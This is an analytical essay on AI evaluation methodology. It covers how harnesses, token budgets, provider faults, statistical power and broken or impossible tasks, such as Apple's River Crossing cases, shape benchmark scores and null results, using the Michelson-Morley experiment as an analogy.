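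The gap remained in November, when GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard harness and 100% with an adapter, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The adapter score can no longer show progress, but the two versions of Astra still differ by nearly eight points on the standard harness.

The standard score measures how well a model learns an unfamiliar game when it has to decide what to write down for later. The adapter score measures the model together with the memory features its provider built for it, which is closer to what a customer would use. Astra recovered nearly all the points it lost on the standard harness when it used the adapter, so those losses do not show a limit on its ability to learn the games.

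### The case for a plain harness

ARC Prize still has good reasons to keep the standard harness. If every company supplied its own software, a difference between two scores could come from the software rather than the models. The human testers had no briefing or external tools, so a plain harness makes the comparison with people fairer. It also makes weaknesses easier to see, such as being bad at deciding what to write down, which a harness that saves everything would hide. ARC Prize believes that a future AI with human-like general intelligence should be able to manage without such help.

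The same harness can hinder some models more than others. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning still in the conversation, so discarding it could hurt their performance more than that of models that put their plans in the visible reply. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older type of interface that lacked features already available for Claude. The wording of the instructions can also affect models differently. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* mentions an update to the prompt after GPT and Gemini models responded to the original differently from other models.

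The more serious worry is that a tailored harness can supply the ability the games are meant to test. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, without the model having to do anything.

Schema is a less extreme example. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe it in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens and use it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. When a game scored below 80, the researchers reran it at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better result, which raised the overall score. The model still had to discover the rules, but the designers had told it how to look for them. Since ARC-AGI-3 is partly a test of whether a model can find such a method itself, some of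 the credit for the score belongs to the designers.

The launch paper's example is more ambiguous than ARC Prize suggests. Researchers hired by ARC Prize built harnesses around three public games, and ARC Prize then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. In a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no harness and 97.1% with a Duke University harness that let it search its history of moves using Python code. In another game, BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

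ARC Prize concluded that models can perceive the grid and use the interface well enough, and that success with specially engineered harnesses does not transfer to unseen games. The TR87 result strongly supports the conclusion about perception. It is poor support for the one about transfer, because the Duke harness helped in TR87 even though TR87 was not among the three games the researchers had worked from. The harness did not help in BP35, another new game, but this does not prove that Opus 4.6 was incapable of playing it, since a different harness might have worked.

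It is also hard to draw a permanent line between a model's abilities and those of its harness. According to the launch paper, chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, began as a technique that outsiders wrapped around a model. OpenAI later built it into its own models. ARC Prize expects the best ideas from current harnesses to be built into models too.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) argues that the choice of harness should depend on the claim being tested. To compare models, it recommends a shared harness or a fixed set of them. To find out what a model can do, it recommends the strongest credible setup, including the tools and budget that a capable user would have. The distinction matters when the ability is dangerous. GPT-5.5 did better in OpenAI's simulated cyberattacks when the harness used compaction,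 so a test without it would have made the model look safer than it was. A low score on a plain harness is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot do something, even if that harness is ideal for ranking models.

### Other benchmarks and faulty providers

The harness also affects results outside puzzle games. According to OpenAI's playbook, switching harness changed the results on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. *Singularity-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on building and training AI systems, found that the same model can perform very differently in two harnesses. The research group Epoch AI reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software, changing the harness made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the open model Kimi K2 Thinking.

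Simpler tests seem to be less sensitive to how they are run. Epoch AI tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, with different prompts and sampling settings. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant. With so few questions, a single score in that range has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

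A model can also fail because of the company that runs it. Several providers may host the same open model, and Epoch AI found that their bugs and instabilities were the biggest source of evaluation errors. It ran GPQA-Diamond on several open models through different providers, with four runs each, and the scores varied by provider for every model. Some providers rejected requests because they had received too many. Others returned empty or cut-off answers, or allowed shorter answers than they advertised. These problems were worse for newer models, which evaluators most want to test quickly.

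The type of interface can also affect a model's score. Epoch AI cites the AI company MiniMax, which reports a difference of 23 percentage points on tau-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, between its own interface and the standard one that most providers support. An evaluator who tries to treat models equally by using the standard interface for all of them could therefore seriously underestimate one.

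Epoch AI's provider experiment retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. Epoch nearly always resolves such errors before publishing scores on its website. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that if a model could not produce a full set of outputs, the remaining tasks counted as incorrect. ARC Prize's testing policy also allows it to withhold a result when technical problems prevent a reliable run. That seems better than counting the failures as wrong answers, because a timeout is very weak evidence about whether the model could have solved the task.

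Small error rates do more damage in long tasks than in short ones. If each request has a 1% chance of failing permanently, and one such failure ends the attempt, an agent that needs 50 requests will finish only about 60% of its attempts. A test of single questions would lose just 1% of its answers to the same fault.

When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on Amazon's Bedrock service through the intermediary OpenRouter, the reasoning-effort setting did not reach the model. This fault was harder to notice than a rejected request because the model still answered normally. Its performance was the same at all three effort levels, but someone who had tested only the highest level would have had little reason to suspect that the setting had not been applied.

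## When the effect is too small for the test to register

In 1881 the American physicist Albert Michelson announced that he had disproved the theory of a stationary ether, because his instrument had shown no sign of the Earth's motion through it. The theory predicted that a pattern of light and dark bands would shift by about 0.04 of the distance between two bands. A single reading was accurate only to about 0.08 of that distance, so it could miss the predicted shift even if the instrument was working properly.

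### The expected shift

Michelson's *The relative motion of the Earth and of the luminiferous ether* describes an instrument that uses a glass plate to split a beam of light in two. The two beams travel along arms at right angles to each other, reflect from mirrors at the ends and meet again at the plate. The observer sees a pattern of bands, called fringes, which are bright where the waves arrive in step and dark where they arrive out of step. If one path grows by a wavelength compared with the other, the fringes move by one full spacing.

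Let D be the length of each arm, c the speed of light through the ether and v the speed of the Earth through it. Suppose one arm points along the Earth's motion. On the way out the light chases a mirror that is moving away, and on the way back the plate comes to meet it, so the round trip takes

D/(c − v) + D/(c + v) = 2Dc/(c² − v²)

In that time the light travels 2Dc²/(c² − v²), which is very nearly 2D(1 + v²/c²) because v is much smaller than c.

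Light in the other arm also travels further, because its mirror moves sideways while the light is on its way. If the outward trip takes time t, the light follows a slanted path of length ct while the mirror moves sideways by vt. By Pythagoras, (ct)² = D² + (vt)². The round trip is then 2D/√(1 − v²/c²), or very nearly 2D(1 + v²/2c²).

The difference between the two paths is Dv²/c². Nobody could measure the arms accurately enough to notice this directly, so Michelson rotated the whole instrument. After a turn of 90 degrees the arms have exchanged roles and the difference has changed sign. The fringes should therefore move by

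2Dv²/c²

with D measured in wavelengths. The Earth travels around the Sun at about 30 km per second, which is a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so v²/c² is 10⁻⁸. Michelson's arms were 1.2 metres long, or about 2 million wavelengths of yellow light. The expected shift is 2 × 2,000,000 × 10⁻⁸ = 0.04 of a fringe.

Michelson had calculated 0.08 of a fringe because he overlooked the slanted path and assumed that the Earth's motion did not affect the light in the crosswise arm. He then allowed for the motion of the whole solar system and settled on about a tenth of a fringe as the shift to look for. Alfred Potier pointed out the mistake about the crosswise arm to him that winter, and the Dutch physicist H. A. Lorentz published a thorough analysis of it in 1886.

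### What the 1881 readings could show

The instrument was extremely sensitive to disturbances. In Berlin, Michelson could not work by day, and even at night he could measure the fringes only at intervals after midnight. He moved to a cellar at the observatory in Potsdam, where somebody stamping on the pavement 100 metres away could still make the fringes vanish. He calculated that a temperature difference of a hundredth of a degree between the arms would move the fringes three times as far as the rotation should. The arms also bent as the instrument turned.

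Vibration prevented Michelson from using the fine screw on his telescope, so he had to judge the position of a dark fringe by eye against a ruled scale. Three divisions of the scale covered the distance between fringes, and he estimated to a quarter of a division. Each reading therefore had an error of 1/12 of that distance, or about 0.08, which is twice the corrected prediction.

Averaging many readings reduces an error of this kind. Michelson turned the instrument 20 times, in four series of five turns, and compared the readings with the arm pointing north or south to those with it pointing east or west. His tables give an average difference of 0.022 of a fringe. He made the same comparison for the diagonal directions, where he expected no difference, and found 0.034. With an error that large, the readings are a poor basis for ruling out a shift of 0.04.

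The scatter between the series points the same way. The four north-south results were +0.017, −0.025, +0.030 and +0.067, which gives their average a standard error of about 0.019. Suppose Michelson had agreed to announce a shift only if the average came out at least two standard errors from zero. A real shift of 0.08 would then have passed the test about 99% of the time, but a real shift of 0.04 would have passed only slightly more than half the time. The correction halved the effect and turned a sensitive test into something close to a coin toss. (A standard error based on four numbers is itself rough, so these percentages are too.)

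Michelson's reply was that the readings drifted steadily during each turn. When he fitted a straight line to the drift and subtracted it, the two differences shrank to −0.004 and −0.015, but one of the eight directions still lay 0.018 of a fringe off the line, nearly half of the whole effect. He had already replaced one column of readings in every series with the average of its neighbours because the support had visibly disturbed it.

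Michelson's conclusion that the stationary ether was "shown to be incorrect" did not follow from his readings. It may have been true, and later experiments gave it much stronger support, but a stationary ether could easily have produced what he saw. He seems to have come to think so too. In a letter to Lord Rayleigh in March 1887, which Franklin quotes, he wrote that the Potsdam experiment had never fully satisfied him. He was ashamed to admit that he had left the correction unpublished because so few people had paid attention to the work.

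### A larger effect in 1887

Michelson and the chemist Edward Morley chose to make the effect bigger rather than simply repeat Michelson's experiment. Random errors shrink only with the square root of the number of readings, so making them ten times smaller would have taken about 2,000 turns instead of 20. Errors from bending or heat might not have shrunk at all.

In *On the Relative Motion of the Earth and the Luminiferous Ether* (1887), Michelson and Morley concede that the conclusion of the 1881 experiment "might well be questioned". They wanted a predicted shift "much too large to be masked by experimental errors". Mirrors at the corners of the new instrument reflected the light back and forth several times, increasing the effective length of each arm to about 11 metres, or 20 million wavelengths. At that length, the expected shift was 0.4 of a fringe.

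They also reduced the disturbances. The mirrors stood on a stone 1.5 metres square and 30 cm thick, which floated on mercury so that it could turn without bending, and a wooden cover kept out draughts and sudden changes of temperature. The stone turned once every six minutes, and an observer read the position of a fringe each time it passed one of sixteen marks. They kept the stone moving throughout because they had found that stopping it caused strain effects that lasted at least half a minute.

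The readings still drifted. In the noon sessions the average changed by about 12 divisions of the measuring screw, or roughly a quarter of a fringe, in a single turn. This drift could be distinguished from the effect of motion through the ether because it went steadily one way. Motion through the ether should make the fringes move back and forth twice in every turn, since turning the instrument by 180 degrees puts each arm back on the same line. Michelson and Morley averaged the two halves of each turn. The largest departure from a straight line fitted to their averages is about 0.014 of a fringe at noon and 0.011 in the evening.

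Michelson and Morley concluded that the actual shift was certainly less than a twentieth of the expected 0.4 of a fringe, and probably less than a fortieth. As Franklin points out, they did not discuss whether their instrument could have detected the expected shift, and they hardly needed to. It would have moved the reading by 20 divisions of the measuring screw, and they were tracking changes of three or four. Franklin also estimates their uncertainty more cautiously, at about 0.03 of a fringe, based on the accuracy Dayton Miller later claimed for a larger instrument. Even that is less than a tenth of the predicted shift.

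### From a missing shift to a limit on speed

A null result can still set an upper limit. The shift is proportional to v², where v is the Earth's speed through the ether, so a limit on the shift also limits v. If the shift is less than a fraction f of the expected one, v is less than √f times the orbital speed. If f is a twentieth, the limit is 0.22 of the orbital speed, which Michelson and Morley rounded up to a quarter, or 7.5 km per second. If f is a fortieth, it is 0.16, or roughly a sixth, which is 5 km per second.

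An upper limit is the largest effect that could still exist given that none was seen. Modern physicists state a confidence level for such limits, whereas Michelson and Morley wrote "probably" and "certainly". The fringe shift they looked for is proportional to the square of the Earth's speed through the ether, so the limit on the speed is much looser than the limit on the shift. To halve the limit on the speed, an experimenter has to make the limit on the shift four times smaller.

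The 1881 readings would also have supported an upper limit on the speed. Two standard errors above the average is about 0.06 of a fringe, compared with the 0.04 expected at orbital speed. That puts the limit at √1.5 times 30, or about 37 km per second. Michelson could have published that figure safely, and readers would have seen that he had not yet ruled out 30.

An upper limit also shows that a null result can be decisive about one size of effect and nearly useless about another. In 1902 W. M. Hicks reanalysed the 1887 data and argued that they showed some motion through the ether. Miller reanalysed them too, and in 1933 he put the speed at about 8 km per second, which agreed with the positive results that he and Morley had obtained in the early 1900s. Neither Hicks nor Miller claimed that the readings were wrong. A speed of 8 km per second would have moved the 1887 fringes by only about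 0.03, which equals Franklin's estimate of the uncertainty. So the experiment convincingly ruled out a speed of 30 km per second but was much weaker evidence against 8. In 1955 Robert Shankland and colleagues attributed the positive results to temperature, a disturbance that had worried Michelson from the start.

The limit applies only to the ether's motion past that stone when Michelson and Morley took their readings. They acknowledged that the solar system's motion might by chance have nearly cancelled the Earth's orbital motion that July, and they planned to repeat the experiment every three months. They also suggested trying it on a mountain, under glass or with no cover, in case the ether moved more freely there. A longer light path would not have helped with either problem, because there would have been little or no motion to detect. It also would not have helped if objects shrink along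 their direction of motion by just enough to cancel the shift, as Lorentz and George FitzGerald independently proposed, because the shift would then be zero however long the arms were.

### When a model fails every attempt

Evaluators can calculate an upper limit for AI models too. Suppose a model attempts a task n times and fails every time. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that would make such a run of failures happen just 5% of the time:

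(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 20 attempts, this limit is close to 3/n, which is easier to remember. The table gives the limit for several values of n, and the chance that a model with a 5% success rate would fail every attempt.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Chance that a 5% model fails them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 45% | 77% |
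| 10 | 26% | 60% |
| 20 | 14% | 36% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | almost zero |

A model that succeeds at a task one time in twenty has more than a one-in-three chance of failing twenty attempts in a row, so twenty straight failures are not strong evidence that a model cannot do the task. An evaluator who wants a 95% chance of seeing such a model succeed at least once needs 59 attempts. A single failure is compatible with almost any success rate.

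The limit means that a model with a higher true rate would have failed every attempt less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below the limit, because by Bayes' rule that probability also depends on how likely the ability seemed before the test.

Even a correct limit may not be reassuring if the task is dangerous. By definition, a model whose success rate is at the limit has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts. An evaluator who saw 100 failures therefore can't say much about whether an attacker would succeed in 100 attempts. OpenAI recommends that where attempts can be repeated, evaluators report the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate, since a low rate may still matter if attempts are cheap.

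The formula also makes it easy to overcount the evidence. Suppose an evaluator chooses 20 tasks of some type and has a model attempt each one five times. The 100 attempts are not independent. Imagine a model that always solves 10% of such tasks and never solves the others. It fails all 100 attempts if it can solve none of the 20 chosen tasks, which has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Treating the attempts as independent would give 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. In this example, the extra attempts at each task add no evidence, so the evaluator should use n = 20.

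### When more tokens would have changed the result

A more common mistake is to forget that the limit applies to the model with a particular harness and token budget. If a task has 32 steps and each takes a model about a million tokens, every attempt with a budget of 10 million tokens will end less than a third of the way through. After 100 such attempts, the formula would correctly give an upper limit of 3%, but only for that budget. The same model might finish most of its attempts with four times the budget. Running the test another thousand times at the original budget would lower the limit to 0.3%, which would be even more misleading about what the model can do.

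Evaluators have seen something similar in tests of hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks for the model to attack. One range, called The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's guide to evaluations reports that when AISI raised the token budget on its ranges from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59%. It was still improving at the highest budget AISI tried.

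If the score hasn't plateaued as the token budget grows, an evaluator can't say how well the model would do with more tokens. OpenAI advises describing such a score as the performance under that harness and budget, and as a lower bound on what the model can do. A larger budget is a little like Michelson and Morley's longer light path, because it can reveal an effect that more repetitions would leave hidden. But Michelson and Morley could calculate in advance that ten times the path would give ten times the shift, and no similar formula exists for tokens. The evaluator has to try several budgets and see whether the score levels off.

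The scoring method also matters. AISI plots the average number of steps a model completes, so a model that reaches step 20 scores higher than one that reaches step 5. If it counted only finished attacks, both would score zero, and an evaluator would miss how close the better one came to finishing.

A limit can also go out of date quickly. No model had completed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, until a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had already reported on an earlier version of the same model, and it says that a notable jump in ability can come without the release of a new model.

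### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

Low sensitivity is an even bigger problem in experiments on people, because each participant is expensive and provides only one result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial so far of whether AI models help beginners with laboratory biology. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 people had the internet but no AI.

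The participants worked 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their tasks together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, though they used a harmless virus. Staff gave them goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

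Few people in either group completed the core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −9.9 to +6.9. The group with AI was 0.79 times as likely to succeed, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

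When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. With about 75 people in each group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. But the tasks turned out to be much harder than the planners thought, and nine successes in total were too few for a useful comparison.

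They later calculated what the trial could have detected, given how few people succeeded without AI. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have detected the improvement only 36% of the time. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the trial would have detected it 73% of the time.

The trial made the effect its designers expected very unlikely when measured in percentage points, but not when measured as a ratio. They expected AI to raise the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%, a gain of 21.6 percentage points. The interval for the gain ends at 6.9 points, which also excludes the forecasters' estimate of 15. But the designers' expected gain was also roughly a doubling, and a doubling is well inside the interval for the ratio. When almost everybody fails, even a large relative improvement amounts to only a few percentage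 points. It seems fair to say that the models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, and that the main result leaves open whether they doubled a small chance of success.

Recruiting more people would have been a slow way to fix this. By the standard formula, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 12% with 90% sensitivity requires about 450 people in each group, six times as many as took part. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, though most of that was fixed, so the cost would not have risen in proportion to the number of people.

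The other option is to measure a more sensitive outcome. In the easiest of the trial's core tasks, growing cells, 68.8% of the group with AI succeeded compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance by the trial's test. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, more people completed the step with AI than without it.

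These results suggest that AI helped somewhat, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The 22 steps are not independent, because a person who starts a task is counted at its early steps and may go on to reach the later ones. Leaving out people who dropped out can also bias a randomized comparison. When Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI would multiply the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit. They designed that analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

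### Whether the participants or the models fell short

Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, argues in METR's account that the trial may underestimate what models can do in the world, since many participants may have been slow to learn how to use them. Participants had four hours of general training before the trial. Some used the models constantly and others barely at all, and 40% of the group with AI never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failing experiment might have been a good way to ask what was wrong.

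Hong and colleagues checked whether people who used the models more did better at growing cells, and found no significant relationship. They take this as evidence against a simple link between more AI use and more success. The evidence is rather weak, because this too is a null result from an insensitive test. The interval for the effect of heavier use runs from reducing the odds of success by 29% to multiplying them by 2.7. People also chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions.

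The users' inexperience is appropriate for testing whether ordinary beginners benefited from the models of mid-2025, but it makes the trial much weaker evidence about whether those models could have helped a determined person who had spent months learning to use them. The second question matters more for judging the risk of a deliberate attack, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

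The models often gave bad advice, so the participants were not the only weak point. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the conversations and laboratory notebooks from the DNA assembly task. Part of this task needs no manual skill, only working out from the sequences which pieces fit together and by what method. In the original analysis, 56 people in the group with AI appeared to have got the pieces right but only 12 of them finished the task, which made it look as though most had failed at the bench.

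But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people made their last attempt with a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% from the original count. The reanalysis can't prove that the others would have succeeded with better advice, and the people who chose correctly may have been more capable overall. Still, it is hard to blame clumsiness for the failures of the other 27, whose choices on the screen had already ruled out success.

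This changes what to expect from a repeat of the trial. Better models would have made little difference if manual skill had been the main obstacle. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, however, the models of 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and they handle badly written questions better. Four leading models came out while the trial was running, and Righetti proposes holding such trials about every six months so that people don't have to judge untested models by the results of earlier ones.

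## When the tasks or the grading make success impossible

If nobody could complete a task, or if the grader rejects correct work, a model fails every attempt whether or not it has the ability. The test then has no sensitivity, and a better harness or a larger token budget doesn't help. More attempts only make the result look firmer. Anthropic warns that when a leading model scores 0% over many attempts, the cause is usually a broken task rather than an incapable model.

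*The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), started a long argument about whether the models or the tests were at fault. The researchers gave puzzles to "reasoning models", which write out long private reasoning before they answer. The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be meeting fundamental barriers to general reasoning, but some of their largest puzzles had no solution.

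### Apple's four puzzles

In Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. The player therefore has to move the n − 1 smaller disks out of the way, move the largest disk, and then move the smaller disks back on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so n disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

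Checker Jumping has n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space between the colours. The checkers slide or jump forwards until the colours have changed places, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents must cross a river in a small boat. An actor may be with another actor's agent only if their own agent is there too, because the agents try to poach each other's clients.

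Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The model had to list every move, and a simulator checked them one by one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did almost perfectly on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which needs 31 moves, but the models began to fail at seven or eight disks. In River Crossing with only three pairs, which has an 11-move solution, Claude went wrong after about four moves. Near the point of collapse the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

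### Why six pairs cannot cross

The boat had two seats for two or three pairs and three seats for larger groups. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that with three seats the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. This is an established result with a short proof by counting.

Suppose there are agents on both banks. An actor separated from their own agent would then be with someone else's, which the rules forbid, so each bank must hold only complete pairs. Any crossing that starts and ends with agents on both banks must therefore carry complete pairs, and a three-seat boat has room for only one pair. If one pair crosses and one pair brings the boat back, the group has made no progress.

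Now take six pairs, with all six agents on the left bank. The boat has three seats, so a crossing that splits the agents leaves at least three pairs on the left. Somebody then has to bring the boat back. If that puts all the agents back on the left bank, the group has to try again. Otherwise the agents are still split, which means the boat brought back one pair and at least four pairs are now on the left. To finish, the last agents on the left must leave together in one crossing, but there are at least four of them and the boat can take only three.

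Three seats are just enough for five pairs. Three agents cross, leaving two pairs behind. One pair returns, making three pairs on the starting bank, and the three agents from those pairs cross together. A fourth seat removes the limit on the number of pairs, because two pairs can cross and one can return, which moves one more pair over on every round trip.

Apple's grader gave every attempt at the impossible cases a zero. A model that correctly replied that there was no solution would have scored the same as one that listed nonsense.

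In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the cases with six or more pairs, explaining that the best boat size becomes four, which changes the structure of the puzzle and makes it less suitable for testing planning. This explanation understates the problem, because those cases cannot be solved with the boat they had provided. They also replied that the correction leaves their main finding intact, since most of the models had already collapsed at three pairs.

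### The length of a Tower of Hanoi answer

Lawsen made a similar complaint about Tower of Hanoi, where the answer can be too long for the model to write. Each move takes about 10 tokens. The table gives the length of the shortest answer and the chance of writing it without a mistake if the model gets each move right 99.9% of the time.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the moves | Chance of no mistakes |
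|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | almost zero |

With a limit of 64,000 tokens, 13 disks are therefore impossible, and writing out the moves for 12 leaves only about 23,000 tokens for working out the answer. Apple's revised version stops at 12. But the limit cannot explain failures at eight disks, where the moves take up only about 4% of it.

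Lawsen's first version had seemed to explain those failures too. In it, Lawsen assumed that a model had to write out the whole list of moves again at every step, which put the limit at six or seven disks, very close to where the models failed. Readers objected that the models did not do this. Lawsen then corrected the limit to 12 or 13 disks and conceded that most models collapse well before it. Lawsen next suggested that the models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. The evidence was a social-media post where a model broke off its list "to avoid making this too long". Sukhareva objects in *On Illusion of Thinking* that this is one output from one run.

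Small errors add up over a long answer, as the last column shows, but they don't seem to fully explain the failures either. A model that solves 97% of five-disk puzzles should still solve about 77% of eight-disk puzzles if it makes mistakes at the same rate per move. DeepSeek-R1, one of the models Apple tested, solved 18.2%. The first mistake in an eight-disk answer typically came around move 40. The models seem to have made more mistakes per move on larger puzzles, which neither the token limit nor a constant error rate predicts.

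Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise figure. Sukhareva replies that the models had probably memorised the program, since solutions are easy to find online. That may well be true, but it would also explain why the models did no better in Apple's own tests when Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm in the prompt. Their difficulty was carrying out hundreds of steps without a slip. The algorithm did not help in Checker Jumping either, although the models were probably less familiar with that puzzle.

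Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether this counts as a failure of reasoning. According to The Decoder, Lawrence Chan of METR thinks a model shows good judgment when it looks for an alternative to writing thousands of error-prone steps by hand. Shojaee and colleagues compare this to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration. Both positions are reasonable, but they concern different claims. Apple had good evidence that the models of early 2025 were bad at executing long procedures in text, but much weaker evidence of a fundamental barrier to reasoning.

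### What survived the correction

Lawsen's comment spread widely as a refutation of Apple, which Lawsen had not intended. Claude Opus had written most of it. According to The Decoder, Lawsen later described it as a joke full of errors. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen's account of learning from a researcher that real conference submissions were often about as bad. "That's when I realised I'd messed up," Lawsen wrote. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, used the admission to dismiss the comment. But the River Crossing objection is correct whatever Lawsen intended, and anyone can check it by counting the seats in the boat.

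A better defence of Apple is that accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, which is solvable. Sukhareva made this point while also calling the impossible cases the paper's biggest weakness. The drop at three pairs remains even when those cases are removed, so the fault in the task explains only some of the failures.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, first released in July 2025, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used only solvable cases of River Crossing, with two to 100 pairs and boats of two to four seats, and ran each case ten times. The model reliably solved the case with 100 pairs and four seats, which takes nearly 200 crossings. It had the most trouble with four and five pairs in a three-seat boat, where very few sequences of crossings work.

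The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds, because the solution mostly repeats the same round trip. It is more telling that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with any of the two-seat puzzles, on which Apple's defence depends. The failure at three pairs was real for the models Apple tested, but not all reasoning models of the time shared it.

The results on Tower of Hanoi gave Apple more support. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues kept each answer short by asking for only a few moves at a time, starting from the position the model had reached. The model still failed more often as they added disks, and did badly from about eight. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They did badly with as few as four disks, and often made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

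If a model is asked for only a few moves at a time, the output limit can't explain its failure, but mistakes can still accumulate, and one bad move anywhere ruins the attempt. Gemini's success with nearly 200 river crossings suggests that length alone was not the obstacle. The moves in Tower of Hanoi follow a less repetitive pattern, so it is easier to lose one's place.

### Newer models on the same puzzles

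By 2026, the best models could solve larger versions of these puzzles. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. In River Crossing, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro stayed reliable, while the other models often failed from the second level on. In Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got through the fourth level. GPT-5 Pro lasted longest in Checker Jumping, but every model had failed by the fifth or sixth level.

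In Utsho and colleagues' own formula, the chance of success is roughly the reliability of one step raised to the power of the number of steps. A model with constant 99.9% reliability per step therefore falls from 36% at ten disks to 2% at twelve, as the table above shows. So an abrupt collapse doesn't imply that a model is matching patterns instead of reasoning, though they take it as a sign of this. They also kept the token budget the same at every level and counted an answer as a "collapse" if it was incomplete or their program could not read it, so some of the collapses could be due to length or format.

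The published checker for Checker Jumping has the opposite fault, because it could pass an illegal solution. The rules allow a jump only over a checker of the opposite colour, but the procedure tests only whether the middle square is occupied. This fault therefore cannot have caused the models' failures on that puzzle.

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports better results for Blocks World, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro succeeding on this kind of puzzle. Gemini 3.0 Pro's reasoning grew in proportion to the length of the plan, whereas the models Apple tested had cut their reasoning short when the puzzles became hard. Companies have since replaced all of these models with stronger ones, so even the genuine failures are a poor guide to what models could do by the end of 2026.

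### Correct answers that CORE-Bench rejected

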